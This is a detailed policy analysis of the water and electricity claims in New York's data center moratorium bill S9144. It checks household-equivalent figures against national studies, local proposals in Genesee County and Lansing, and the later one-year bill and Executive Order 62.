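| 1.5 | Evaporation removing all the servers' heat | 119 | 3.1 |
| 1.63 | Microsoft's Arizona average | 129 | 3.3 |
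| 1.8 | AI data centers | 143 | 3.7 |
| 2.8 | Water-cooled chillers | 222 | 5.7 |
| 9.0 | One Arizona data center in summer | 713 | 18.3 |

The figure of 2.8 liters per kilowatt-hour for water-cooled chillers comes from EPRI, which compared them with a liquid cooling system that uses dry coolers and needs only 0.2 liters. A 150 MW data center running all year would use 970 million gallons with the chillers and 69 million with the dry coolers. If every AI server in the country used water-cooled chillers, the total would still be less than a third of the bill's figure. The last row is slightly under 18.5 million because Food & Water Watch rounded 2.38 gallons up to 2.4.

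### Estimates from 2026

*Small Bottle, Big Pipe* (Han, Li and colleagues, 2026) came out in March, a month after the sponsors introduced the bill. Pengfei Li and Shaolei Ren, who wrote it with two colleagues, also wrote the paper that Food & Water Watch relied on for its 2.4-gallon figure. The new paper projects that all US data centers will consume 60 to 110 billion gallons on site in 2030, and withdraw 80 to 150 billion, if water use per kilowatt-hour stays at its 2024 level. If the industry cuts that rate by 10 percent a year, the totals could fall by half.

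At 38,938 gallons per household, the withdrawals would supply 2.1 to 3.9 million homes. This is the best recent figure to compare with finding 8 because it covers every kind of data center and allows for several years of growth.

Han and colleagues based their estimate on what companies report instead of on simulated cooling systems. They used the sustainability reports of five hyperscale operators, which had about 86 percent of the computing load at hyperscale sites in 2024. Rented data centers use more electricity in total than hyperscale ones, but the seven rental companies the researchers examined had only 22 percent of the computing load at rented sites. If the companies that don't report use more water than those that do, the estimate is too low.

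Reporting by the biggest companies is incomplete as well. *Reviewing fleet average onsite water and infrastructure energy efficiency* (Koomey, 2026) found that seven of the top twenty data center operators worldwide publish no WUE. Some of the others count water withdrawn, some count water consumed, and some don't specify which. Amazon Web Services has the lowest reported rate, followed by Meta. Amazon Web Services paid for the research, and the paper states that the authors kept full editorial independence.

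Cooley and Shimabuku collected annual figures for 65 facilities around the world, most of them probably large. Together, the facilities withdrew about 11 billion gallons of water in a year. The median facility withdrew 44 million gallons and the largest 1.4 billion, so a few sites account for much of the total. It would take more than 5,800 data centers, each consuming as much as the average one in this group, to evaporate 720 billion gallons a year. Current counts of US data centers, including many small ones, range from about 1,500 to nearly 5,000.

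According to Han and colleagues, 60 to 110 billion gallons would be 4 to 7 percent of all the water that homes, offices, factories and other customers of US public systems consume. By the same measure, 720 billion gallons evaporated by AI servers would be nearly half.

### Water at the power plants

Critics of low estimates of cooling water usually object, fairly, that they leave out the water consumed in generating electricity, which is most of the total. Shehabi and colleagues estimated that generating electricity for US data centers consumed nearly 800 billion liters of water (about 210 billion gallons) in 2023, twelve times what the data centers used directly. Thermal power plants evaporate water to cool their steam, and reservoirs behind hydroelectric dams lose it from their surface.

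Other studies find a smaller gap. Cooley and Shimabuku give a range of 2.4 to 12 times direct use. Much of the spread comes from differing estimates of direct use, since a higher WUE reduces the power plants' share. Using a WUE of 1.8 liters per kilowatt-hour instead of the laboratory's average lowers the ratio to about three.

Including the water used at power plants would have made finding 8 much more accurate. Tripling the laboratory's 2023 totals for direct and indirect use together gives about 680 billion gallons, enough for 17.5 million American households. This is close to the bill's 18.5 million only by coincidence, because Food & Water Watch arrived at 720 billion gallons without counting any water at power plants. The group wrote in its 2025 fact sheet that generating the electricity "comes with its own water footprint", on top of the water for cooling.

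The sponsors ruled out this reading with the words "just for cooling the servers". The laboratory's numbers would have supported a claim that a tripling of data centers would take that much water for cooling and power generation combined. That claim would still have needed some caution, because Li and colleagues also cite a lower national estimate for power generation, 3.1 liters per kilowatt-hour instead of the laboratory's 4.52. The lower estimate would reduce the total to about 12 million households, and new solar and wind farms, which use very little water, would reduce it further.

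### Water that doesn't come back

Another reply is that more of each gallon is lost in a data center than in a home. Most water used inside a home goes down the drain, and a treatment plant can return it to a river. Data centers evaporate about 75 percent of the water they withdraw, compared with roughly 12 percent for other users of public water, according to Han and colleagues.

Data centers look much worse when the comparison counts only the water that users consume. If households consume 12 percent of their indoor water, each loses about 4,700 gallons a year. At the national average rate, AI servers would evaporate 38 billion gallons, as much as about 8 million households lose. At 1.8 liters per kilowatt-hour, they would evaporate as much as more than 30 million households lose. These numbers are very rough because the 12 percent is an average for all kinds of customers, including those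 who water lawns.

This is a good reason to worry about data centers in dry places, where people downstream depend on returned water. But the sponsors compared cooling with the "water usage" of households, and the group divided by all the water a home uses indoors. If the group had counted only the water that homes use and don't return, its 720 billion gallons would equal the amount for about 154 million households, more than the country has.

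### The hottest days

Annual totals also leave out peak demand, which worries water utilities most. A utility has to build pumps, pipes and treatment plants for the day of highest demand, and data centers that rely on evaporation need the most water during heat waves. Han and colleagues found that a data center's use on its peak day is often six times its daily average and sometimes more than ten times. The ratio for hospitals is usually below three. A data center that averages 500,000 gallons a day may need 3 million gallons of daily capacity, most of which sits unused for much of the year.

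If data centers keep using water at their 2024 rate, Han and colleagues expect them to need 697 to 1,451 million gallons a day of new capacity nationwide by 2030. New York City's water system supplies about 1,000 million gallons on an average day. The new capacity would be worth $7 billion to $58 billion. With steady improvements in efficiency, the need would fall to 227 to 604 million gallons a day.

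Finding 8 would be closer to right if it described peak days, and a summer rate would also make more sense there. Han and colleagues estimate that data centers will need 697 to 1,451 million gallons a day of new water capacity for their hottest days. At 107 gallons per household a day, that equals the average indoor use of about 6.5 to 13.6 million American homes. But this compares a peak with an average, the same mistake as in finding 3, and Food & Water Watch calculated an annual total. Its 720 billion gallons averages almost 2 billion gallons a day, which is more than even the high end of Han and colleagues' estimate for the hottest days.

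The local effects can still be severe. In Newton County, Georgia, a developer asked for 6 million gallons a day, which could have used up the county's entire surplus. A representative of the water authority said "we just don't have the water". In a Wisconsin town with less than 2 million gallons of spare daily capacity, a request for 1.2 million gallons a day led to upgrades that cost the developer more than $100 million.

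Even with funding, new water supply can take years to build. A data center in Indiana may have to wait until 2031 for its full 8 million gallons a day, because the regional project to supply it, which will cost more than $1 billion, will take about six years. In Virginia, county officials recorded that raising one data center's supply from 2 to 8 million gallons a day would limit the water available for other development in the area.

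A developer that can't get enough water can install dry coolers, which use almost no water but may need more power on hot afternoons, when other electricity demand is also high. At one company's new sites in Louisiana, evaporative cooling is expected to cut electricity demand by 25 to 35 percent compared with dry cooling at the time of year when the regional grid is under the most pressure.

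## Cooling water for the data centers proposed in New York

Finding 8 covers the whole country, and the sponsors gave no water figure for New York. The state's two best-documented proposals would use very little cooling water if the developers build them as they now describe them. Stream's 500 MW data center in Genesee County would use about 20,000 gallons a day, close to the 18,000 that Cooley and Shimabuku give for a large office building. If all 9,000 MW of proposed data centers used water at that rate, they would use about as much as 3,400 households use indoors. They would use as much as about 200,000 households at the national average rate, and as much as 3.9 million at the Arizona summer rate on which finding 8 is based.

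### No statewide estimate

No state agency, university or Great Lakes body appears to have estimated how much water New York's data centers use, or how much the proposed ones would use. In July 2026, the conference of Great Lakes St. Lawrence Governors & Premiers published a two-page overview, *Data Centers in the Great Lakes St. Lawrence Region*. It gives regional figures for electricity, but for water it gives only the national total of 17 billion gallons in 2023 and states that "less is known about water use in the region".

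Fewer than a third of data centers track their water use, according to *Data centers are increasing in the Great Lakes* (Alliance for the Great Lakes, 2025). State permits don't supply the missing data either. New York requires a permit for any non-farm system that can withdraw 100,000 gallons a day or more, but a data center that buys water from a town's mains isn't withdrawing it itself. In July the state was still working out how to measure data centers' water demand, according to *Why New York State put giant data centers on hold* (Randolph, 2026). Regulators have since put surface water and groundwater on the draft list of subjects for an environmental review, *New York data center review will examine utility costs* (2026) reports.

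By a very rough estimate, existing data centers in New York use about 370 million gallons of water a year, or 1 million gallons a day. Cooley and Shimabuku cite an estimate that data centers used 2.8 percent of the state's electricity in 2023. That share of the 140.5 TWh sold in the state in 2024 is about 3.9 TWh. The water estimate assumes that the sites match the 2023 national average of 0.36 liters per kilowatt-hour. This is its weakest assumption, because nobody has published the mix of cooling systems in New York.

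### What "closed-loop" means

The amount of water a site uses depends on how heat leaves the building, but the term "closed-loop" describes only the fluid that cools the servers.

In a closed loop, pumps circulate water or another coolant between the servers, where it picks up heat, and cooling equipment, which removes the heat. A dry cooler does this without evaporating water, but a cooling tower can evaporate millions of gallons from a separate supply while the loop stays sealed. A developer could truthfully call either design closed-loop. Hybrid coolers run dry for most of the year and spray a mist of water on the hottest days.

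A lake cooling system takes in cold water, passes it through a heat exchanger and returns it warmer, so it withdraws a huge amount of water but consumes little. New York's examples are power plants. The coal plant that used to run on the Lansing site had a permit to take 245 million gallons a day from Cayuga Lake, mostly to cool steam. State permits allow the Greenidge plant on Seneca Lake to withdraw 139 million gallons a day and discharge 134 million, according to a court decision published by the New York State Unified Court System. The 5 million gallon difference is between two legal limits, so it doesn't measure evaporation. Neither Stream nor TeraWulf has proposed lake cooling.

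### Stream at STAMP

Investigative Post's *STAMP data center could jack up power bills* (2025) reports that Stream first proposed a 250 MW data center at the STAMP industrial park that would use 10,000 gallons of water a day, and now proposes one of 500 MW that would use 20,000 gallons a day. Orleans Hub's *Stream Data Center at STAMP offers ‘generational revenue’ for Genesee County* reports that the project's backers described a closed-loop air cooling system at a local meeting and said it would use "very minimal water".

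Twenty thousand gallons a day is 7.3 million gallons a year. At an 80 percent load factor, the site would use 3.5 TWh of electricity a year, so it would use about 0.008 liters of water per kilowatt-hour. That is one sixtieth of 0.48 liters, the top of the range that Berkeley Lab projected for the national average in 2028.

It isn't clear what the 20,000 gallons are for. Opponents at NY Renews point out in *Tell NYSDEC to take lead agency status for Project Double Reed* that Stream's plan includes 20,000 gallons a day of sanitary wastewater, which comes from toilets and sinks. If that is the same water, almost none of it is for cooling. But the planned staff barely changed between the two versions, from 122 jobs to 125, while water and power both doubled. The 20,000 gallons would also be 160 gallons a day for each employee, more than the 107 that the calculation behind finding 8 assumes for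 a whole household. Stream may have used a rule of thumb based on the size of the building, or some of the water may go to equipment.

The local supply makes a design that uses much more water difficult. Genesee County has committed 200,000 gallons a day to the whole park, according to *Let's Talk About STAMP* by Rachel Barnhart, a legislator in neighboring Monroe County, whose water authority sells Genesee County water from Lake Ontario. At 0.48 liters per kilowatt-hour, Stream would need an average of 1.2 million gallons a day, six times the park's allotment. At finding 8's rate of 2.4 gallons per kilowatt-hour, it would need 23 million gallons a day. The two pipeline projects that bring lake water to the entire county will supply 5 million gallons a day once the second is finished.

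Barnhart doesn't consider 20,000 gallons a large amount, and notes that the park's only current tenant, a vacuum pump maker, uses 30,000. She is more concerned about electricity, because a site that doesn't cool with water needs more power. Critics also worry that the whole park could outgrow its 200,000 gallons, since its promoters say it can handle a million.

### TeraWulf in Lansing

The water plans for the former coal plant on Cayuga Lake have changed at least twice. TeraWulf, a company that started in bitcoin mining, originally said it would take no water from the lake. *Independent Assessment of the Proposed Cayuga Data Campus* (Earls and Kreps, 2025), by two Cornell professors, reviewed the 138 MW first phase. It described thirteen dry coolers and a closed loop that TeraWulf would fill once with about 300,000 gallons of drinking water and then only top off in small amounts. The professors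 wrote that they took no direction from TeraWulf, but they assessed the company's own design.

TeraWulf's chief operating officer gave residents a different figure, saying that a single 50 MW building would need 250,000 to 300,000 gallons on its first day, according to Route Fifty's *A data center could be coming to an upstate New York town* (2025). At that rate, 138 MW would take about 690,000 to 830,000 gallons. The discrepancy is odd but not very important, because the local drinking water system supplies about 2.5 million gallons a day and can produce 9 million.

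Assemblymember Kelles, who sponsored the Assembly version of the moratorium, didn't believe TeraWulf's Lansing site would use only dry cooling. According to Tompkins Weekly's *TeraWulf attorneys call for resignation of Lansing officials, withdrawal of moratorium*, she argued that records of water withdrawn and returned at the company's other New York site, on Lake Ontario, suggested a hybrid system that could consume millions of gallons of lake water a day in Lansing.

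Part of her prediction seems to have come true for a while. According to an opponents' petition, *Reject the Development of an AI Data Center on Cayuga Lake*, TeraWulf told the town's planning board on 27 April 2026 that it might use up to 700,000 gallons of lake water a day for mist cooling on particularly hot days. For a 300 MW site at 80 percent load, that is 0.46 liters per kilowatt-hour. Even on those days, the hybrid would have used water at about the rate projected for the average American data center over a whole year. At Finding 8's rate, the site would have needed nearly 14 million gallons a day.

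In November, TeraWulf replaced that plan with a single building of up to about 300 MW. The company says its air-cooled closed loop would take no lake water for routine cooling, according to *Lansing residents press TeraWulf on Cayuga Lake data center* (2026). Because that statement covers only routine cooling, it could still allow misting in a heat wave. TeraWulf aims to submit updated plans and technical studies in February, which should settle this if the town hasn't barred data centers by then.

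A state permit has added to the confusion. In April the Department of Environmental Conservation allowed the site's owner, Cayuga Operating Company, to withdraw up to 1,008,000 gallons a day from the lake until 2031. TeraWulf's chief executive owns that company, according to The Cornell Daily Sun's *TeraWulf Affiliate Approved to Draw 1 Million Gallons Per Day* (2026). But the permit is for maintenance, sump pumping and dust control, and the owner can't legally transfer it to TeraWulf. Officials also said it doesn't apply to any future data center, as *State slashes Cayuga Lake water withdrawals by 99% in major decision* (2026) reports. Misting with 700,000 gallons a day would be well above the state's permit threshold, so TeraWulf would presumably need its own permit.

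The million gallons is what one pump would draw if it ran at 700 gallons a minute all day, every day, so it isn't a forecast either. The department presented the permit as a cut from 245 million gallons, which was also misleading, because the coal plant had closed in 2019 and was using far less than its old limit.

### How much a closed loop loses

Food & Water Watch and the industry disagree widely about leaks and other losses. In its April fact sheet, Food & Water Watch wrote that closed-loop systems commonly lose 25 percent of their water each month. TeraWulf's web page *Our Impact* describes a fully sealed system whose fluid needs renewing only every 7 to 15 years. A loop that lost a quarter of its volume each month would need the equivalent of three full refills a year, at least twenty times as much as TeraWulf's page implies.

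Part of the disagreement may come from the ambiguity of "closed-loop", since Food & Water Watch's description includes systems that rely on evaporation to some degree. These need more replacement water than sealed systems with dry coolers.

The disagreement makes little difference to the total amount of water, though. At the high end of the operating chief's figures, a 300 MW site would hold 1.8 million gallons. If it lost a quarter of that every month, it would use 5.4 million gallons a year, or about 15,000 a day. That is 0.01 liters per kilowatt-hour, a tiny fraction of what a cooling tower uses. The loss rate matters more for pollution, because operators add chemicals to prevent corrosion, and these leave with the water when the system leaks or operators flush it.

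Two closed-loop projects in Wisconsin, where the climate is similar, suggest that Stream's figure is plausible. Microsoft expects its Mount Pleasant data center to use 8.44 million gallons a year, or about 23,000 a day, and to return about 6 million gallons of the annual total to the municipal system (Daily Reporter, 2026). It plans to replace the water in the loop about every six years. Vantage expects its Port Washington site to use about 22,000 gallons on a peak day. These are also developers' projections, so they don't prove that such sites use this little water in operation, but one of the 65 data centers in Cooley and Shimabuku's sample withdrew only 270 gallons a day.

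Vantage compared its 22,000 gallons to the water used by 65 typical homes, or about 340 gallons per home. At the 107 gallons per household given in finding 8, the same amount would supply more than 200 homes.

### What 9,000 megawatts would need

At an 80 percent load factor, data centers with a combined 9,000 MW would use about 63 TWh of electricity a year. The calculation for the national average rate is:

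63 billion kilowatt-hours × 0.48 liters = 30 billion liters, or 8 billion gallons

8 billion gallons ÷ 38,938 gallons = about 205,000 households

The table repeats this calculation for other rates. The first two rows scale up from capacity instead, because water for staff or for replacing leaks doesn't depend much on server load.

| Assumption | Billion gallons a year | Households |
|---|---|---|
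| Every site like Stream's plan | 0.13 | 3,400 |
| Dry coolers, with loops losing 25 percent a month | 0.16 | 4,200 |
| 0.14 liters per kWh, Microsoft's Virginia average | 2.3 | 60,000 |
| 0.48 liters per kWh, top of the 2028 national projection | 8.0 | 205,000 |
| 1.8 liters per kWh, estimate for AI data centers | 30 | 770,000 |
| 2.4 gallons per kWh, the rate behind finding 8 | 151 | 3.9 million |

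These figures are illustrative. Every row assumes that developers build everything they have requested, which NYISO doesn't expect. In November it forecast 1,700 MW of new data centers by 2036. At the same load factor and 0.48 liters per kilowatt-hour, those would use about 1.5 billion gallons of water a year, enough for 39,000 households. The last four rows also assume that all the electricity reaches the servers. Excluding the overhead typical of AI sites would lower those rows by about an eighth.

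The bottom row can be ruled out for New York. Its total of 415 million gallons a day is more than 40 percent of what New York City's water system supplies, and it assumes desert summer conditions all year. Half of the requested power is for St. Lawrence County, on the Canadian border, where outside air is cold enough to cool servers for much of the year. Microsoft's Virginia rate is a better guide to what an efficient operator could achieve in New York, although it reflects the company's equipment as well as the weather.

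If most developers choose dry coolers, as Stream and TeraWulf now say they will, the total would be near the top of the table. But the two projects add up to only 800 MW, and designs can change before construction, as TeraWulf's did when it briefly switched to misting. Sites that mist on hot days would use more water over a year than the dry designs but less than the national average, and they would take most of it in a few weeks of summer.

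Dry cooling also moves some of the water use to power plants, because the fans and chillers need more electricity. At the two national rates that Li and colleagues cite, generating 63 TWh would consume about 52 to 75 billion gallons of water a year, several times as much as cooling the data centers would at the national average. New York's rate could be quite different. Earls and Kreps describe the Lansing area's power as about 80 percent emission-free, but it includes nuclear plants, which use a lot of water for cooling.

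## How the figures were used after the bill was introduced

The sponsors amended S9144 in the spring of 2026 but left findings 2, 3 and 8 unchanged. Over the next few weeks, supporters restated the electricity figure in several ways, some better than the original, and almost stopped using the water figure in their campaign. The household comparisons don't seem to appear in either the one-year moratorium that legislators passed in June or Governor Hochul's executive order in July.

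### The amended bill

It isn't clear whether the bill was amended before or after PolitiFact published its "Mostly False" rating on 7 May. The New York State Senate's text of the amended version, S9144-A, gives only the date of the original bill. BillTrack50's legislative tracking page, *NY S09144*, still listed the unamended version in mid-April, and the amended version was online by 13 May.

The exact order may not matter much. Amendola and Lombardi's sources include statements from Krueger's office dated March to May, so the office knew before the rating, and probably before the amendment, that a fact-checker was checking the op-ed's version of the doubling claim.

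The sponsors changed other parts of the bill. They extended its electricity cost rules to public power authorities, including the one on Long Island, and renamed the main study. The original bill required a generic environmental impact statement, according to Nixon Peabody's *New York State proposes sweeping data center moratorium and regulatory review* (2026). Such a statement is a formal review of a whole class of projects instead of a single site. S9144-A calls the study an "environmental impact report".

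### Supporters' versions of the electricity figure

| Date | Source | Data centers | Power | Household comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 February | S9144, finding 3 | Not given | More than 9,000 MW | About double the state's total |
| 5 March | Krueger and Kelles | Not given | 9.5 GW | About double the state's total |
| April | Food & Water Watch | Not given | More than 9,000 MW | About 1.5 times the state's total |
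| 13 May | Gonzalez | 48 | 11 GW | 11 million households |
| 1 June | Sierra Club | More than 30 | 10,000 MW | None |
| 1 June | Kelles | Not given | Not given | Nearly twice the state's total, at full demand |
| 5 June | Gonzalez | 28 | 9,682 MW | None |

In May, Gonzalez said that 48 data centers had been in the queue earlier in the year (Food & Water Watch, *Lawmakers, Advocates and Alarmed New Yorkers Rally for AI Data Center Moratorium*, 2026). NYISO's lists for January and February have 48 requests, but only 35 appear to be for data centers.

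The wording probably came from the press. Misdary reported on the news site Gothamist that 48 "projects" were seeking more than 11 GW, enough for roughly 11 million households. In a WNYC radio interview, *Gov. Hochul Wants Tech Companies to Pay For Data Center Power Costs*, she described the queue as almost 50 data center requests. She said her conversion, 1 GW for about a million households, was rough.

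That conversion is based on each household using a constant 1 kilowatt, or 730 kilowatt-hours a month, which is 27 percent more than the 576 that Krueger's office used. At the office's rate, 11 GW would supply about 14 million New York households if the data centers ran at full power, and about 11 million at a load factor of 80 percent. So Gonzalez's household number is reasonable for 11 GW of requests, but only because the high figure for household use happens to offset the missing load factor. The same calculation gives about 9.6 million households for the 35 apparent data centers on the January list.

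Her number is also hard to reconcile with the bill she was promoting. Eleven million is 1.4 times the number of households in New York, but the 9,000 MW in finding 3 would supply 9 million households at 1 kilowatt each, only 15 percent more than the state has.

The two June claims in Food & Water Watch's *NY State Legislators and Advocates Demand AI Data Center Moratorium* (2026) are closer to the evidence. Roger Downs of the Sierra Club said that more than 30 "hyperscale" data centers would draw an estimated 10,000 MW. NYISO's list for 31 May has 38 apparent data centers totaling 10,842 MW, so his numbers are slightly low if anything. "Hyperscale" is an overstatement, because about a quarter of the data centers on the January list were below 100 MW. Downs also said that the total would exceed New York City's "total daily power usage", but did not specify whether he meant the city's average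 load or its peak.

More than three weeks after the fact-check, Kelles said that the proposed data centers could use nearly twice as much electricity as all the state's households "if operated at full demand". That condition makes her claim much better than finding 3. Running 10,842 MW at full power all year would use 95 TWh, or 1.87 times what New York's residential customers used in 2024. The queue had grown enough to make "nearly twice" defensible as an upper limit. At a load factor of 80 percent, the multiple would be 1.5. Both multiples depend on developers building every project.

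Four days later, Gonzalez counted 28 large data centers in the New York State Senate's *NY State Senator Kristen Gonzalez Passes Data Center Moratorium* (2026), 20 fewer than in May, and didn't explain the change. She may have counted only the bigger projects, since the January list has 26 data centers of 100 MW or more, totaling about 9,000 MW.

In the same release, Gonzalez wrote that data centers make up 4 percent of the country's energy demand today and are on track to triple that in three years, which is faster than the national tripling in finding 2. The likely source is Berkeley Lab's 2024 report, but that report projected at most a tripling over the five years to 2028, and three of those years had already passed when Gonzalez wrote. In the laboratory's June 2026 update, even the high estimate for 2030 is 2.8 times the 2026 level.

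### The water figure and the news coverage

The national figure of 18.5 million households stayed in S9144-A, but supporters hardly used it in the final weeks of the session. Neither of Food & Water Watch's May and June releases gives an amount of water. Gonzalez's 5 June release says only that data centers use "billions of gallons of water a year", which is true of the country as a whole.

No news outlet appears to have presented the 18.5 million as a figure for New York. PolitiFact checked only the electricity claim. Inside Climate News' report on the June vote, *New York State Gets One Step Closer to a Data Center Moratorium*, mentioned that data centers need water for cooling but gave no quantity.

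Some reporters exaggerated NYISO's electricity forecasts. The news site THE CITY, in a story carried by the Brooklyn Eagle, reported that NYISO expected demand could rise by nearly 70 percent by 2030. On WNYC, Misdary cited an increase of 50 to 90 percent over the next decade, mostly from AI data centers. The baseline forecast in NYISO's 2025 Gold Book is for the state's electricity use to grow by 7 percent by 2030 and 17 percent by 2035. The reporters' figures may be forecasts for a much later year.

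THE CITY was more careful with the queue and stated the uncertainty. It counted about 30 projects that "could become possible data centers", with an average size of nearly 300 MW, or a little under 9,000 MW in total. That is close to the bill's figure.

### How opponents and NYISO responded

Opponents argued about jobs, investment and regulation, and do not seem to have disputed the sponsors' figures. Khara Boender of the Data Center Coalition, an industry group, said a moratorium would signal that the state was "closed for business", Inside Climate News reported. The head of the state's pipe trades union objected to losing a year of construction work but not to the rest of the one-year bill. The Taxpayers Protection Alliance's *State Bill of Shame* (2026) said S9144-A would effectively kill any data center proposal in New York through its long pause, costly reviews and renewable energy requirements.

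The closest thing to a reply on electricity was the Business Council of New York State's memo against the one-year bill, *S.10642 (Gonzalez)/A .11560 (Rules/Barrett)*. The council argued that potential data center demand had "helped expose, but is not the cause" of the state's energy problems, which it blamed largely on the state's own limits on energy resources. The council therefore accepted that the demand could be large but disputed who was responsible for the shortage.

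A stronger reply would have been that most of the requested power may never be needed. But industry groups had little reason to argue this, because it would have cast doubt on their own members' projects.

NYISO's public comments supported the general concern. Kevin Lanahan, its vice president of external affairs, told THE CITY that the state wasn't adding enough supply to meet forecast demand. NYISO has also said that data centers will complicate efforts to retire old gas plants, according to Inside Climate News. Neither point depends on the state getting 9,000 MW of data centers, since NYISO finds a shortage with far less.

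### The one-year bill

S10642 replaced S9144-A in the Senate. Gonzalez's 5 June release also calls it S10462, apparently a typo. She and Assemblymember Didi Barrett introduced the legislation on 1 June, according to *New York lawmakers plan to OK one-year data center moratorium* (French, 2026). *New York eyes nation-first moratorium on data centers* (WXXI News, 2026) reports that Assembly Speaker Carl Heastie called it a compromise after advocates had sought a three-year ban.

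On 4 June the Senate substituted the Assembly's version, A11560, for S10642, according to LegiScan's *Legislative Research*. Both houses passed it that day. Best Law Firms' *New York State Legislature Passes First-in-the-Nation Data Center Moratorium* gives the votes as 44–16 in the Senate and 102–39 in the Assembly.

The 9,682 MW demand figure associated with this bill comes from Gonzalez's press release. Her list of the bill's provisions contains no forecast or household comparison. Its only megawatt figures are size thresholds of 20 MW for the moratorium and new electricity and water rates, and 5 MW for efficiency goals and labor standards.

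*New York Lawmakers on Track to Halt Data Center Construction* (Bloomberg Government, 2026) reported in June that Hochul had until December to approve the bill. It had not yet reached her desk on 2 December, according to *New York Lawmakers Say the State's Data Center Moratorium Doesn't Go Far Enough* (Dalban, 2026). Gonzalez and more than 100 other New Yorkers called on her that day to sign it, according to a Food & Water Watch release carried by Targeted News Service.

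### The executive order

Hochul had said before the vote that municipalities should decide on data centers. On 14 July she imposed her own pause through Executive Order 62. It is narrower than the bill because it covers only data centers of 50 MW or more and applies only to discretionary permits from the Department of Environmental Conservation. Local permits can go ahead, as can state applications that were already complete.

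ISOC LIVE's *New York State E.O. 62* summarizes the order section by section. Hochul cited nearly 12 GW of data center requests in NYISO's queue as of May 2026, more than 8 GW of which had entered in 2025. The summary includes no household comparison or quantity of water.

Hochul's figures closely match the Public Service Commission's from February, but the commission was counting all large loads, not just data centers. Her staff probably reused the commission's numbers, relabeled them as data centers and gave them a later date. It is less likely that they counted data centers afresh, because the data centers on the 31 May list add up to only about 11 GW. Law firms then repeated the 12 GW figure as data center demand, for example in DLA Piper's *Executive Order pauses DEC permits for data centers in New York* (2026).

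Even so, the order describes the queue more accurately than finding 3 does. It calls the 12 GW "requests", and it justifies the pause partly by the risk that utilities and ratepayers will pay for equipment to serve demand that never fully materializes.

### What the state has to count

The table compares the studies in the three measures. Its entries for the one-year bill and the order are based on summaries by Gonzalez's office and ISOC LIVE.

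| | S9144-A | One-year bill | Executive Order 62 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capacity | Number, size, location and capacity of data centers | Number of data centers | Not listed |
| Electricity | Amount used and how it is generated | Energy use | Energy demand |
| Water | Amount used for cooling, sources, discharge and evaporation | Water use | Water use and quality, plus a review of withdrawal rules |
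| Projections | For both proposed and projected data centers | Not listed | Not listed |
| Timing | No sooner than 18 months after becoming law | Within 18 months of becoming law | Up to a year for the main study; 14 July 2027 for the water report |
| Status in early December 2026 | Replaced by the one-year bill | Passed but unsigned | In force, with the study under way |

S9144-A would have produced the most useful numbers, because it required the most detail. The Department of Environmental Conservation would also have had to consult NYISO, and the draft would have gone through at least 120 days of public comment and hearings in nine regions.

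The study had weaknesses too. It had an earliest date but no final deadline, and the department could have based its projections only on data available when the law took effect. The queue grew by about 2,000 MW between January and May, so those projections could have been badly out of date by the time the report appeared.

Under the one-year bill, the pause lasts twelve months but the report isn't due for eighteen, so the state could start issuing permits again six months before it has the results.

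Under the executive order, the pause on permits lasts until the Department of Public Service submits its final study. The study should take up to a year, according to the governor's announcement in Orleans Hub's *NY puts one-year moratorium on large-scale data centers*. According to Thompson Hine's *New York Hits Pause on Hyperscale Data Centers* (2026), the department had 60 days, until 12 September, to start the proceeding. It also had 90 days, until 12 October, to report on how the companies that own the transmission lines study new large loads. The Department of Environmental Conservation will produce a separate water report and has to assess whether its withdrawal rules capture the full water demand of large users such as data centers.

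Regulators have a draft list of subjects for the main study, but as of early December, no state agency appears to have published a draft of the study or a total for the electricity and water used by New York's data centers.
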